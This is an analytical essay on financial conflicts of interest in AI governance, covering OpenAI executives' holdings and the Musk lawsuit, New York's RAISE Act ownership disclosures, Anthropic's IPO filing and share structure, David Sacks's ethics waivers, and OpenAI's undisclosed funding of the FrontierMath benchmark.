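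Four days later, state attorneys general asked the SEC to examine OpenAI's filings closely before it sold shares to the public. Wegmann and colleagues saw a copy of the request signed by six states, while the West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI* lists ten, led by Montana. Four states probably joined after the Journal obtained its copy. According to Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026), the attorneys general wanted OpenAI's conflicts of interest and its dealings with executives on the public record because state pension funds would probably be "forced buyers" of the shares.

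The trial ended before Comer's deadline. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that on May 18 the jury took about two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, and did not consider whether his complaint had merit. The verdict was advisory, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, but the judge dismissed the case the same day and Musk promised to appeal. OpenAI therefore won without any court deciding whether its executives' investments had improperly influenced its deals.

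| Who received information | When | What was missing | What they could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's old board | Until November 2023 | Much of Altman's portfolio, according to the Journal | Dismiss him | Dismissed him, then reversed within five days |
| Senators | May 2023 | His stakes in possible suppliers | Question him further, legislate | No known action on his holdings |
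| OpenAI's new board | Since his return | Unclear, because the policy is secret | Reject deals, require him to sell | No Helion investment, but a power agreement |
| Judge and jury | May 2026 | The size of Brockman's outside stakes | Remove both executives if Musk won | Dismissed the case as too late |
| House Oversight Committee | May 2026 | OpenAI's policies and committee records | Issue a subpoena, propose laws | No public reply, briefing or subpoena by early December |
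| SEC | May 2026 | Whatever OpenAI has not yet filed | Require fuller disclosure, investigate | No public step on Altman's holdings by early December |

The fullest list of Altman's stakes went to a court that decided the case on the basis of a filing deadline. The directors who could have used such a list in 2023 apparently never had one. The new board can reject a deal or make Altman choose between his job and a stake, and Taylor's testimony suggests that it is now well informed. Outsiders cannot check whether it is without seeing the policy, and even the House's main investigative committee did not have the policy when Comer requested it.

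Congress and the SEC may have acted without saying so publicly. OpenAI may have briefed the committee privately, and SEC staff may have raised the matter while reviewing the company's confidential filing. The SEC declined to comment on the attorneys general's letter. Wegmann and colleagues note that the agency has been bringing fewer cases over alleged Wall Street wrongdoing under its current chairman, Paul Atkins. OpenAI's decision not to list its shares in 2026 removed a deadline that might have forced an answer. States do investigate AI developers, but the multistate inquiry that Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* concerned harm to users, not executives' holdings.

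### Rivals, reporters and one party's committee

Nobody at OpenAI volunteered most of these facts to the public. Journalists found some, and lawyers for Musk, who owns a competing AI business, obtained others through sworn testimony. Two days before the trial, Musk warned Brockman that Brockman and Altman would soon be "the most hated men in America". OpenAI's lawyers made the message public, but the judge did not let the jury hear about it.

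The officials had political loyalties. Comer had supported Musk's work at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting project, and all ten attorneys general were Republicans. Raw Story, a partisan left-leaning outlet, relayed the complaint in *GOP zeroes in on Sam Altman for self-dealing* that Republicans were investigating Altman while ignoring the Trump family's investments. Party hostility cannot fully explain the investigations, because Altman was also an ally of President Trump.

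A hostile lawyer's reasons for producing an exhibit, such as one showing Altman's stake in Helion, do not make its figures wrong. The bigger problem is that lawsuits expose only some executives' holdings. Altman's became public in such detail because he had a rich enemy with grounds to sue, and executives without one have had no such list read out in court. The public record is therefore not evidence that OpenAI's leaders are more conflicted than those of other developers.

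Selection also affects which questions get asked. Comer asked about investments and audit procedures, and the attorneys general asked about losses to pension funds. Someone overseeing safety would probably worry more about Brockman's stake in OpenAI, which he agreed was worth close to $30 billion. If delaying a risky model cut OpenAI's value by 5 percent, he would lose about $1.5 billion on paper. Brockman testified that his financial interests come second to OpenAI's mission. Comer cited Brockman's outside stakes but did not ask how OpenAI keeps his larger stake in the company from influencing decisions about releasing models.

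Congress's power to compel answers is selective too, because the majority party controls it. House Democrats wanted the heads of AI companies to testify under oath in August 2026, but only the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, could make that happen, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*.

### Elon Musk's companies and government role

Musk's conflicts are much easier to see than Altman's, because most of his wealth is in companies he runs, and public filings often disclose such holdings. He leads Tesla and SpaceX, and in 2023 he founded xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. SpaceX later bought xAI, with Musk on both sides of the deal. Brockman said that Musk, on leaving OpenAI's board, had threatened to start a rival lab inside Tesla. He started xAI outside Tesla instead, and Tesla shareholders sued him in 2024, arguing that xAI had taken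 talent and resources that belonged to Tesla. The shareholders could learn without a disclosure form that he owned both companies, but they went to court because Tesla's directors had not stopped him.

SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, well ahead of OpenAI. The attorneys general's worry about forced buyers also applies to SpaceX. In SpaceX's case, SOC Investment Group asked the SEC to check whether the company's financial figures were accurate and reliable.

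Musk's government role shows that public knowledge of a conflict may change little. He advised Trump and led DOGE in 2025 while his companies held federal contracts. The White House said he would file a confidential financial report and excuse himself if a conflict arose. Musk would therefore be the first to judge whether he had a conflict, and the public could not check his decisions against his report.

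Musk met Trump in the Oval Office in December 2025, after leaving the government. Trump reportedly spent hours talking to Grok, asked it how Venezuelans would react to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro, and was impressed. He ordered the capture a few weeks later. House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) described the episode in an October letter to Trump and objected that he had consulted an error-prone chatbot but not Congress.

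Trump knew who owned Grok, so he would have learned nothing new from a disclosure. Musk no longer held an official post, so he had nothing to recuse himself from, and the conflict-of-interest statute exempts the President. The Democrats were in the minority and could not summon either man. They could remind the White House that the President's prompts and Grok's replies belong to the United States and must by law be preserved.

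## Do filings about owners and investors tell overseers what they need?

Investors often have as much at stake in a developer's decisions as its executives do, and they rarely have to explain themselves in court. From January 1, 2027, New York will require the largest developers to name some of their investors. Section 1428 of the state's General Business Law, part of the RAISE Act, bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the cost of oversight.

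Publicly traded developers have to disclose less about their owners than private ones do. A private developer must list everyone who beneficially owns 5 percent or more of it, and everyone who did so in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer must list only current owners of 50 percent or more. Many publicly traded companies have no owner that large and could leave the list blank. A private subsidiary of a publicly traded company, such as xAI under SpaceX, seems to fit both rules, because the text published by the New York State Senate applies each rule to the developer "or the ultimate parent".

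Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or the reported information changes materially. The state will publish a list of the developers that have filed. The state must leave out their contact details, which suggests that it could publish the rest of the statement, but section 1428 doesn't require it to name the owners.

A developer that fails to file, or fails to correct false information, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day plus any oversight costs it owes. The state must first give notice and hold a hearing, and it may choose not to impose the penalty. A year of penalties would total $365,000. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, which means the company takes in that amount about every three minutes. Anthropic would probably worry more about being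 caught operating without a valid statement than about the fine.

### What New York could do with the names

A list of owners might help state officials find a foreign government behind an investment fund, or notice that the same investor owns large stakes in two developers that each blame the other for the pace of releases. But they could spot the shared investor only while both companies were private. Once one of them listed its shares, an investor with 20 percent of each would appear only in the private company's statement.

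Very large investments can also fall below the 5 percent threshold. In late 2026 OpenAI was trying to raise up to $20 billion at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). An investor who supplied all $20 billion would own about 1.6 percent of the company and could become one of its most important backers without appearing on New York's list.

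Tracing the people behind an investment company has become harder. The federal Corporate Transparency Act was supposed to make companies report their beneficial owners to the US Treasury. Orrick's *FinCEN Permanently Lifts Certain Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) explains that US companies and US persons are now exempt. New York therefore has one fewer register to check if a developer names a US shell company as an owner and misidentifies the people behind it.

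Even if the list is complete and accurate, Section 1428 gives the state no power to reject an owner, order a sale of shares or delay a model because of who would profit from it. The list could still help in a lawsuit, because knowing who stood to gain might help explain why a developer misled the public. The state attorney general can sue large developers for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports. A developer's false claim to be following its safety framework could lead to such a case. The law firm Davis Polk counts the duty to publish and follow that framework among the Act's most significant obligations.

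The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, which collects the statements and is part of New York's Department of Financial Services, could ask for more than names. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and the Act lets the office write rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes. The office opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026. In principle, it could require developers to report contracts that make their funding depend on sales. A developer might reply that legislators chose the ownership thresholds and did not ask the office to go further.

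The office also needs people to read what it receives. In September it had only just made its first full-time hire (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), and the attorney general's AI unit was still recruiting in mid-November. Money should be less of a problem, since large developers must each pay a proportionate share of the system's cost. They cannot withhold the money if the office displeases them, so the arrangement resembles Gujarat's central pool more than a fee paid to an auditor the developer chose.

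### What a stock listing brings into the open

New York's 50 percent rule makes sense only if federal securities law already reveals who owns a listed company, and to a large extent it does. Anyone who acquires more than 5 percent of a class of a listed company's voting shares must report the stake publicly, generally within five business days if they may try to influence control of the company. The company must also list these holders in its prospectus (the document it gives to people buying its shares), along with the shares its directors and top executives hold. Holders above 5 percent also count as related persons, so the rule on related-party transactions covers the company's deals with them.

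| | New York, private developer | New York, publicly traded developer | Federal rules, listed company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners named | 5% or more, now and in the past five years | 50% or more | Above 5% of a class of voting shares |
| Directors' and top executives' shares | Only if above the threshold | Only if above the threshold | Yes |
| Deals with insiders | No | No | Above $120,000, if the interest is material |
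| Who is sure to see it | The state office | The state office | Anyone |

The federal rules concern voting shares, which leaves a gap that matters for AI developers. An investor that holds only non-voting shares can own a tenth of a company without reporting the stake, and the stake does not make it a related person.

Congress designed the securities disclosure system for people deciding whether to buy or sell, and a fact can matter to a safety regulator without affecting the share price. Publication also doesn't mean that an official has vouched for a filing's contents. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document.

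### Who controls Anthropic

The public could not read Anthropic's registration statement until October 26, 2026, nearly five months after the company first filed. The statement took effect on November 18, and the company priced 980 million shares at $83 each that day, with trading due to start on Nasdaq the next day (Anthropic, 2026). Existing shareholders were selling about $2 billion of the $81 billion offering, and the company was selling the rest. The price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026).

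The listing came six weeks before section 1428 takes effect, so New York's looser rule should apply to Anthropic. At that valuation, a 5 percent owner would hold about $75 billion of shares, and the rule would not require disclosure of their name.

The registration statement describes five classes of shares, which separate the right to vote from the right to profit.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
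|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public shareholders and others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

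Class F makes New York's 50 percent rule hard to apply. The founders' company has more than half of the general votes, but its single share carries no right to money. Anthropic should list that company if an "interest" in section 1428 includes votes, but it may have nobody to list if the term means a share of the profits. The office could settle this in its instructions for the form.

The trust is the kind of structural remedy that Moore and colleagues wanted for auditors. Anthropic intends its trustees to be "financially disinterested" and to include experts in AI safety and national security. If the trustees choose most of the directors, then most of the people voting on whether to delay a dangerous model would be chosen by trustees who would lose nothing from the delay. An overseer would want to know how strictly Anthropic defines "financially disinterested", because a trustee with a large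 holding in Amazon or Google, for example, would gain indirectly when Anthropic did well.

Mowshowitz concluded from the registration statement that the founders and employees, acting together, can overrule the trust. He expects the founders to run the company more or less indefinitely, with the trust taking over only once enough of them have left. Employees of AI companies commonly own shares in their employer, so the people able to overrule the disinterested trustees may well have a stake in the outcome. At OpenAI in 2023, employees had to threaten to resign to reverse the board's decision. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found in the contracts attached to the filing that Anthropic's employees have a formal vote on certain matters and lose their Class E shares if they leave for a competitor.

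Rijo also found two agreements that permanently give Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, the right to vote shares belonging to two charities. Voting power alone makes someone a beneficial owner, so a list of owners could attribute those shares to Amodei even though only the charities profit from them. An overseer should count the shares when assessing his control but not when assessing his financial motives.

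Federal law requires all this information for public shareholders, but they can do little with it beyond selling their shares or suing if the prospectus misled them. The founders' company could outvote the holders of Class A shares even if they all voted the same way. Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which exempts it from some requirements for independent directors. In the 72-country study of self-dealing, laws scored highly when they let shareholders without a stake in a deal vote it down. Anthropic's public shareholders have very little power to do that.

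### Contracts that reward speed

Anthropic's largest backers get no votes from their Class N shares, but they have other kinds of influence. Amazon had invested $18 billion in the company, and Google had a $10 billion option to buy shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Anthropic has in turn promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud service by April 2036. In the first half of 2026, 48 percent of its revenue came through marketplaces that cloud companies run, up from 11 percent in 2023. A company like Amazon can thus be a developer's investor, supplier and sales channel at once, and can have influence without a board seat.

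The contracts Rijo examined show how closely these roles are connected. Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets. Amazon's funding depends partly on how much computing capacity arrives, and its stake cannot exceed 12 percent. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt, instead of cash for the chips Anthropic leases. The notes normally carry 9 percent interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt each quarter instead of paying. A $1 billion note would grow to about $1.56 billion after five years without payments.

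An investor's revenue target can make delaying a release much more expensive. Suppose an investor has promised a developer $10 billion if its revenue for the year reaches $70 billion. The developer expects $71 billion if it releases a new model in September, and $68 billion if it waits until December to finish the safety tests. By waiting, it would lose $3 billion in sales and miss out on the investor's $10 billion. The developer would have had to give shares in return for the $10 billion, so missing out on it is not a loss in the same sense, but a company with computing bills to pay might need the cash just as badly.

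This is probably the most useful information in the filings for anyone overseeing safety, but Anthropic blacked out part of it, the revenue targets. Federal rules let a company black out contract terms that it treats as confidential and that are not material, meaning not important to a reasonable investor. An investor deciding whether to buy at $83 may well not need the exact target, but a regulator who knew the target and its deadline could look most closely at any model released just before that deadline.

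Anthropic may not feel this pressure very strongly. Mowshowitz reports that it had $131 billion on hand before the offering, which would raise about $79 billion more before fees, and that its cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026. A company with $210 billion can afford to miss a payment from Google. But the filing lists $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, according to *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026). Mowshowitz puts all of Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, which presumably includes more than leases. Anthropic can meet bills of that size only if its revenue keeps growing quickly, whoever owns its shares.

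By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's registration statement says the company plans to use AI to improve its own AI and will lose business to rivals if it fails. He also reads it as saying that Anthropic will accept evaluators working inside the company but does not intend to slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. Amodei had earlier called on AI companies to slow the development of more powerful models, and Altman and Musk later backed the idea, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). The two positions are compatible, but the registration statement is more specific about the conditions for slowing down. It also deserves more weight, because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus but not over a hopeful speech.

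Google's position is harder to interpret. It gains when Anthropic grows, because it owns part of the company and sells it computing power, but it also competes with Anthropic through its Gemini models. A six-month delay at Anthropic would hurt Google as an investor but help it as a rival. An overseer who learned of the stake would not know which way to correct for Google's bias, so disclosure is more useful here as a reason to ask questions than as a reason to discount what Google says.

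### What the filings leave out

Outsiders can fill some of the gaps by comparing different companies' filings. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared the amended prospectus that Anthropic filed on November 10 with what its suppliers, investors and hosts had told the SEC that year. It counted 18 ties, with Google's shares in Anthropic and its cloud contract counted separately.

| Who named the tie | Number of ties | Examples |
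|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 4 | Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale, SpaceX |
| Only Anthropic | 8 | Nvidia |
| Only the other company | 4 | Akamai |
| Neither | 2 | – |

Anthropic's prospectus did not mention Akamai, a company that runs computing networks, although Anthropic had committed about $11.6 billion to it. That may be too little to matter to shareholders next to $800 billion of commitments, but the omission shows that a regulator who relied on the prospectus alone would miss multibillion-dollar suppliers. Akamai disclosed its side of the arrangement only because it also files with the SEC, and a private supplier might not have disclosed it at all.

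Companies that name each other in filings may still disagree about the value of their tie. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes differ by $15.7 billion. There may be good accounting reasons for the difference, but an overseer trying to judge the size of Amazon's stake would need to know which figure to use.

The tie with SpaceX, which owns the rival developer xAI, shows that competitors depend on one another. For a safety regulator, a partner's right to cut off a developer's chips may matter more than a 6 percent shareholding. Whether a partner could withdraw computing power during a dispute, or demand a faster schedule in exchange for more of it, depends on the detailed terms of each contract, which companies can also black out.

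Filings also contain little information about the shares of ordinary staff, including the people who test models. Suppose the head of safety testing at a company worth $1.5 trillion owns $50 million of its shares, or about 0.003 percent, which is far below any ownership threshold. Unless they are a director or one of the top executives, no rule described here would require the company to report the holding. Yet $50 million could easily influence their judgement about whether a model is ready, and their opinion probably counts for more in that decision than a pension fund's.

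Federal rules on pay disclosure are moving further from what a safety regulator would need. To reduce the burden on listed companies, the SEC has proposed limiting how many senior officers must report their earnings and which perks companies must declare, according to Law360's *SEC Finally Issues Proposal To Limit Exec Pay Disclosures*. Investors might not need these details, but an overseer looking for a bonus that depends on a launch date would have fewer disclosures to search.

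### OpenAI's unpublished filing

OpenAI submitted its own registration statement confidentially in June 2026 but has since put off its listing, and the reported reasons have changed. In late June, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. In September the company ruled out listing that year, and The National reported that OpenAI was putting safety first. *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) quoted Altman calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public". By December 1 OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027. It had also cut its private fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion and lowered the valuation it sought from at least $1.4 trillion, because investors had shown less interest than expected.

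These explanations can all be true, since a company may worry about safety and also want a better price. But they have different implications for an overseer. A developer that delays its listing to avoid shareholder pressure is protecting its freedom to slow down, while one waiting for a higher valuation has a reason to impress investors in the meantime. Outsiders must choose between press reports until the company files a public registration statement, which would have to describe its risks and finances in terms it could be sued over.

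The public also knows about OpenAI's dealings with related parties mainly from the trial and from reporters. These dealings include the power agreement with Helion. OpenAI has not had to publish a list of them or say how much it pays such companies in total. A public registration statement would have to include these deals, normally going back about three years. Altman's recusal from a deal would not excuse the company from reporting it.

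Even that list would have a large gap, because the federal rule generally does not treat an executive's interest in a deal as material if it comes only from owning less than 10 percent of the other company. Altman's third of Helion is well above the limit, but his $633 million of Stripe shares would probably fall below it, because Stripe is worth far more than $6.3 billion. An executive's temptation depends on how much money they could make, which the percentage limit does not measure.

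New York will get some information from OpenAI sooner. If the company is still private on January 1, the stricter ownership rule will apply to it, though apparently not to Anthropic. The rule will stop applying once OpenAI lists its shares, so the state could get its best information about OpenAI's investors for only a few months.

### Extending securities disclosure to private developers

Strauss and colleagues would require large private AI developers to report as listed ones do, which would close the gap between the two companies. The contrast between Anthropic and OpenAI supports their proposal. Both companies are worth more than a trillion dollars by their investors' or their own estimates, and both build models that could cause harm on a large scale. Yet outsiders can study the contracts and voting arrangements of only one, because it chose to sell shares to the public. A developer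 with embarrassing arrangements can keep them private by raising money elsewhere.

Events after October 26 also support the case for disclosure. Within three weeks, readers outside the company had worked out who could overrule the trust, found the blacked-out revenue targets and spotted the missing supplier. These readers had no power over Anthropic, but they gave regulators and legislators a head start on 33 technical exhibits that few officials would have had time to read. They could not have done this with a confidential filing.

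The main objection is that securities law is designed to inform investors. If Congress simply extended it to private developers, they could omit the same funding targets and small shareholdings that Anthropic may omit. They would also be writing for people they hoped would buy their shares. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's filing played down the danger of its technology and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety, to sound like a normal company. If he is right, an overseer who took the filing at face value would underestimate the risks, and might also underestimate how far Anthropic would go to avoid them.

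Going public can strengthen the incentives it exposes. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 percent in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz described as "not good growth", and the company's value implied by prediction markets fell by about 4 percent, or $60 billion for a company worth $1.5 trillion. Executives who see such a reaction to a slow quarter may hesitate to hold back a model and risk another. Private companies face similar pressure when they raise money, as OpenAI found in the autumn, but not every day. This is an argument for requiring private developers to report without pushing them to go public.

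A rule written for safety overseers would differ from the securities rules. It would cover non-voting investors, the pay of people who approve releases, and any contract that makes money or computing power depend on revenue or a launch date. Developers could reasonably object to publishing some of this, since a supplier could use a rival's prices in its next negotiation. Giving a regulator the full contracts in confidence would address that objection, but outsiders would then have to trust the regulator to read them.

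New York could try a modest version without Congress by asking for these contracts under its power to set the contents of the disclosure statement. If an evaluator reported good results two weeks before a $10 billion funding deadline, officials would know to ask who chose the date and whether the testers wanted more time. They would still need a separate legal power to make the developer wait for the answers.

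## Does disclosure keep government advisers and paid evaluators independent?

Some government advisers and evaluators have a stake in AI, because they come from the industry or because developers pay them to test models. US government advisers are a good test of disclosure because the law behind it is unusually strong. An official who works on a matter despite a financial stake in it can go to prison.

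### US ethics law and its exceptions

Section 208 of the US criminal code, which bans conflicts of interest, covers an official's own financial interests and those of a spouse, a minor child, a business partner and any organisation that the official works for or helps to run. A venture capitalist who joins the government and stays at their firm therefore brings the firm's whole portfolio under the ban.

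Nominees for senior posts usually sign an agreement explaining how they will comply with conflict-of-interest rules. The nominee for US Chief Technology Officer signed one in May 2025, which the U.S. Office of Government Ethics (2025) published. It begins with a pledge to stay out of matters that section 208 forbids. The Senate could read the pledge before voting and could have rejected the nominee.

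Special government employees, who are temporary experts who may work up to 130 days a year, don't go through this process. Section 208 applies to them too, but they can usually keep their outside jobs, and many file only confidential disclosure forms.

A waiver lifts the ban, but the person who appointed the official must first find that the stake is "not so substantial" that it is likely to affect the integrity of the official's work. Members of federal advisory committees can instead get a waiver on the ground that the government's need for them outweighs the potential conflict.

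### What David Sacks sold and kept

David Sacks agreed to advise President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency on the condition that he could stay at Craft Ventures, the investment firm he co-founded. He became a special government employee and received two waivers.

The first, on March 5, 2025, concerned cryptocurrency. The Lever quoted the White House counsel, David Warrington, as waiving any conflict over "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry". This allowed Sacks to work on rules for the whole industry, rather than decisions about a single company. By then he and Craft had sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency holdings, at least $85 million of which was his, according to *U.S. crypto czar’s $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025).

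Sacks kept stakes in private cryptocurrency companies. The White House reasoned that these were not substantial because they made up less than 3.8 percent of his investments. But 3.8 percent is $19,000 for an official with $500,000 of investments and $38 million for one with $1 billion. A percentage test therefore lets the richest advisers keep the most money in the industries they advise on, although a billionaire may care less about $38 million than an ordinary official does about $19,000. Outsiders could not convert the percentage into dollars without knowing the total value of Sacks's investments, which Senator Elizabeth Warren requested from the ethics office in the letter that the Senate Banking Committee published.

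The second waiver covered AI. Sacks had sold or was selling his stakes in large AI companies, and the White House said he had started or completed sales of "over 99 percent" of the holdings that might raise a concern. But The New York Times' *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025) counted 449 AI-related investments he still held, directly or through Craft.

Both figures could be correct, because they depend on what counts as an AI company. The White House classed only 11 of the 449 as AI interests and the other 438 as software or hardware companies. The 438 included the data-analysis company Palantir, which advertises AI-powered automation, and 41 of the companies had "AI" in their names. The White House argued in the waiver that many of the software companies did not yet use AI in their core business "in any material way", but it expected many to do so. This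 is a poor reason to disregard them when the adviser's job is to shape the policies under which they would start using AI.

The public filings also omitted the value of Sacks's remaining stakes and the dates he sold the others. A reader could learn the names of hundreds of companies but not whether his interest in them was worth $1 million or $500 million.

### What critics and Sacks said

Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called David Sacks's waivers "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a pardon in advance, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). In *David Sacks’ Financial Conflicts Mean He Can No Longer Credibly Serve*, the advocacy group Public Citizen called on him to resign.

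Sacks replied that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments and that the job had cost him money. The loss is plausible, since AI companies' values have risen sharply, but it doesn't settle whether his remaining stakes gave him a reason to favour the industry. He also said that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers. In the cryptocurrency waiver, though, the White House wrote only that it had consulted the office and made the decision itself. Trump had fired the office's Senate-confirmed director a month before that waiver.

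The evidence that Sacks's investments changed his advice is much weaker than the evidence that he had a conflict. He pressed for fewer limits on AI chip exports, and in May 2025 he negotiated a deal to send 500,000 chips to the United Arab Emirates. Many people without such investments also favoured selling American technology abroad. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a critical profile, notes that he had held investments in the company that makes Nvidia's chips, while his spokeswoman said none of his holdings benefited from the deal. To check her claim, outsiders would need to know when he sold each investment.

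The link is more direct for cryptocurrency. Sacks promoted the GENIUS Act, which regulates stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to keep a constant price. Craft owned 7.8 percent of BitGo, which works with companies that issue stablecoins. The stake was worth more than $130 million at BitGo's 2023 valuation. BitGo advertised that its service "fit perfectly" with the new law. Sacks's spokeswoman said the law contained nothing specifically for BitGo. That is probably true of most laws that help a whole industry, and the waiver covered such laws.

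### Whether anything changed

Disclosure had its largest effect at the start, when ethics officials reviewed Sacks's holdings and he sold many of them. A White House spokeswoman said he stayed out of matters affecting his finances until he had sold the conflicting interests or received a waiver. The waivers then let him take part in the matters they covered, and later revelations had little visible effect.

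| When | What the public learned | What happened around then |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The cryptocurrency sales and first waiver | Sacks went on to promote the GENIUS Act, which passed in July |
| June 2025 | The AI waiver, which the Times dates to March | He had already negotiated the Emirates chip deal |
| November 2025 | The Times's count of 449 AI-related stakes | Eleven days later, Trump signed an order against state AI laws that Sacks had helped shape |
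| March 2026 | His departure from the post | He became co-chair of Trump's science advisory council |

The clearest case of someone stepping in concerned Sacks's plan for *All-In*, the podcast he co-hosts, to host a White House AI forum in July 2025. The podcast asked potential sponsors for $1 million each for access to a private reception and other events. According to the Times's sources, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, did not want the administration to seem to endorse the podcast and had a second host added. Sacks's spokeswoman said the reception never took place and the podcast lost money on the event. Wiles's intervention did not begin with an ethics form; she could act because she learned of the plan in time and had authority over it.

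Sacks left the post in March 2026. He said he had reached the limit on his time as a special government employee, Reuters reported. Senator Warren's office (2025) had already asked him about that limit.

David Sacks still advises the President as chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Hashim (2026) confirmed this on November 6 in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm*, though other sources describe him as co-chair. He is no longer the AI czar; Trump gave that role to Jay Clayton, the national intelligence chief, in October (Duster, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*).

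Sacks still had influence after changing jobs, although Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described him in June as stepping back from daily involvement. *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026) reports that Trump abruptly postponed an executive order on AI on May 21 after Sacks passed on the industry's concerns. The order Trump signed on June 2 asked developers to submit advanced models for a voluntary 30-day review, down from 90 days in an earlier version. MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026) reports that Sacks praised the change because developers could now comply without delaying new models. Companies had complained too, so Sacks may not have been decisive, but this is the kind of decision on which a safety overseer would most want an adviser without a stake.

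R&D World (2026) found that all 13 of Trump's first appointees to his council had a financial interest in AI. Five of them, including Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, were worth a combined $874 billion. The Revolving Door Project counts 12 of the 13 as industry executives or venture capitalists with significant AI investments. These conflicts are well known even without disclosure forms (Huang, for example, profits from selling chips), and the President appointed these people knowing what they owned.

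Ethics forms also miss some relationships that matter. Hashim found in a Utah company filing that two of the three directors of Innovation Council Action, a group that campaigns against AI regulation, are senior executives at Craft. Craft said it was not involved and that its employees may serve on nonprofit boards in a personal capacity. Either way, Sacks's financial disclosures would not have revealed the connection.

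### European and British advisers

The EU's AI Act sets a stricter rule for its scientific panel, whose experts advise the European Commission on general-purpose AI and can alert it to dangerous models. Article 68 requires panel members to be independent of every company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models. Each member must also publicly declare their interests, and the Commission's AI Office must have procedures for preventing conflicts.

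The declaration therefore helps officials and outsiders check a rule about who may serve, whereas Sacks's disclosures became the basis for an exception. The European rule would exclude most of Trump's science council if applied strictly. It also deprives the panel of some expertise, although the Commission can still question people from the industry as witnesses.

In June 2023 Britain chose the entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, even though he was publicly known to have invested in Anthropic and many other AI startups. The institute later tested Anthropic's models. His investments would have been a poor guide to his opinions. Two months before his appointment, he had published an essay in the Financial Times calling for a slowdown in the race to build extremely powerful AI.

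Anyone who discounted Hogarth's advice because he invested in AI would have corrected in the wrong direction. This is a reason to deal with an adviser's stake directly, by having the adviser sell it or recuse themselves from decisions about a particular company, instead of asking readers to guess how it affects the adviser's views.

### A benchmark that OpenAI paid for

Evaluators can have the same problem without holding shares. In November 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. At the time, the best models solved less than 2 percent. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25 percent. Epoch disclosed only then, in an updated version of its paper, that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

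OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them, and had access to most of the solutions. A developer with the answers to a test could train its model on them. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said OpenAI had promised not to do this, but only verbally. He also said that Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding until around o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors.

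The delay mattered most to the mathematicians who wrote the problems. Epoch had told some of them that an AI company was paying but had not named it. Carina Hong, a mathematics student at Stanford, said that six contributors told her they had not known OpenAI would have special access, and that most were unsure whether they would have taken part if they had known. Earlier disclosure could have changed their decision, but by December they had already handed over their work.

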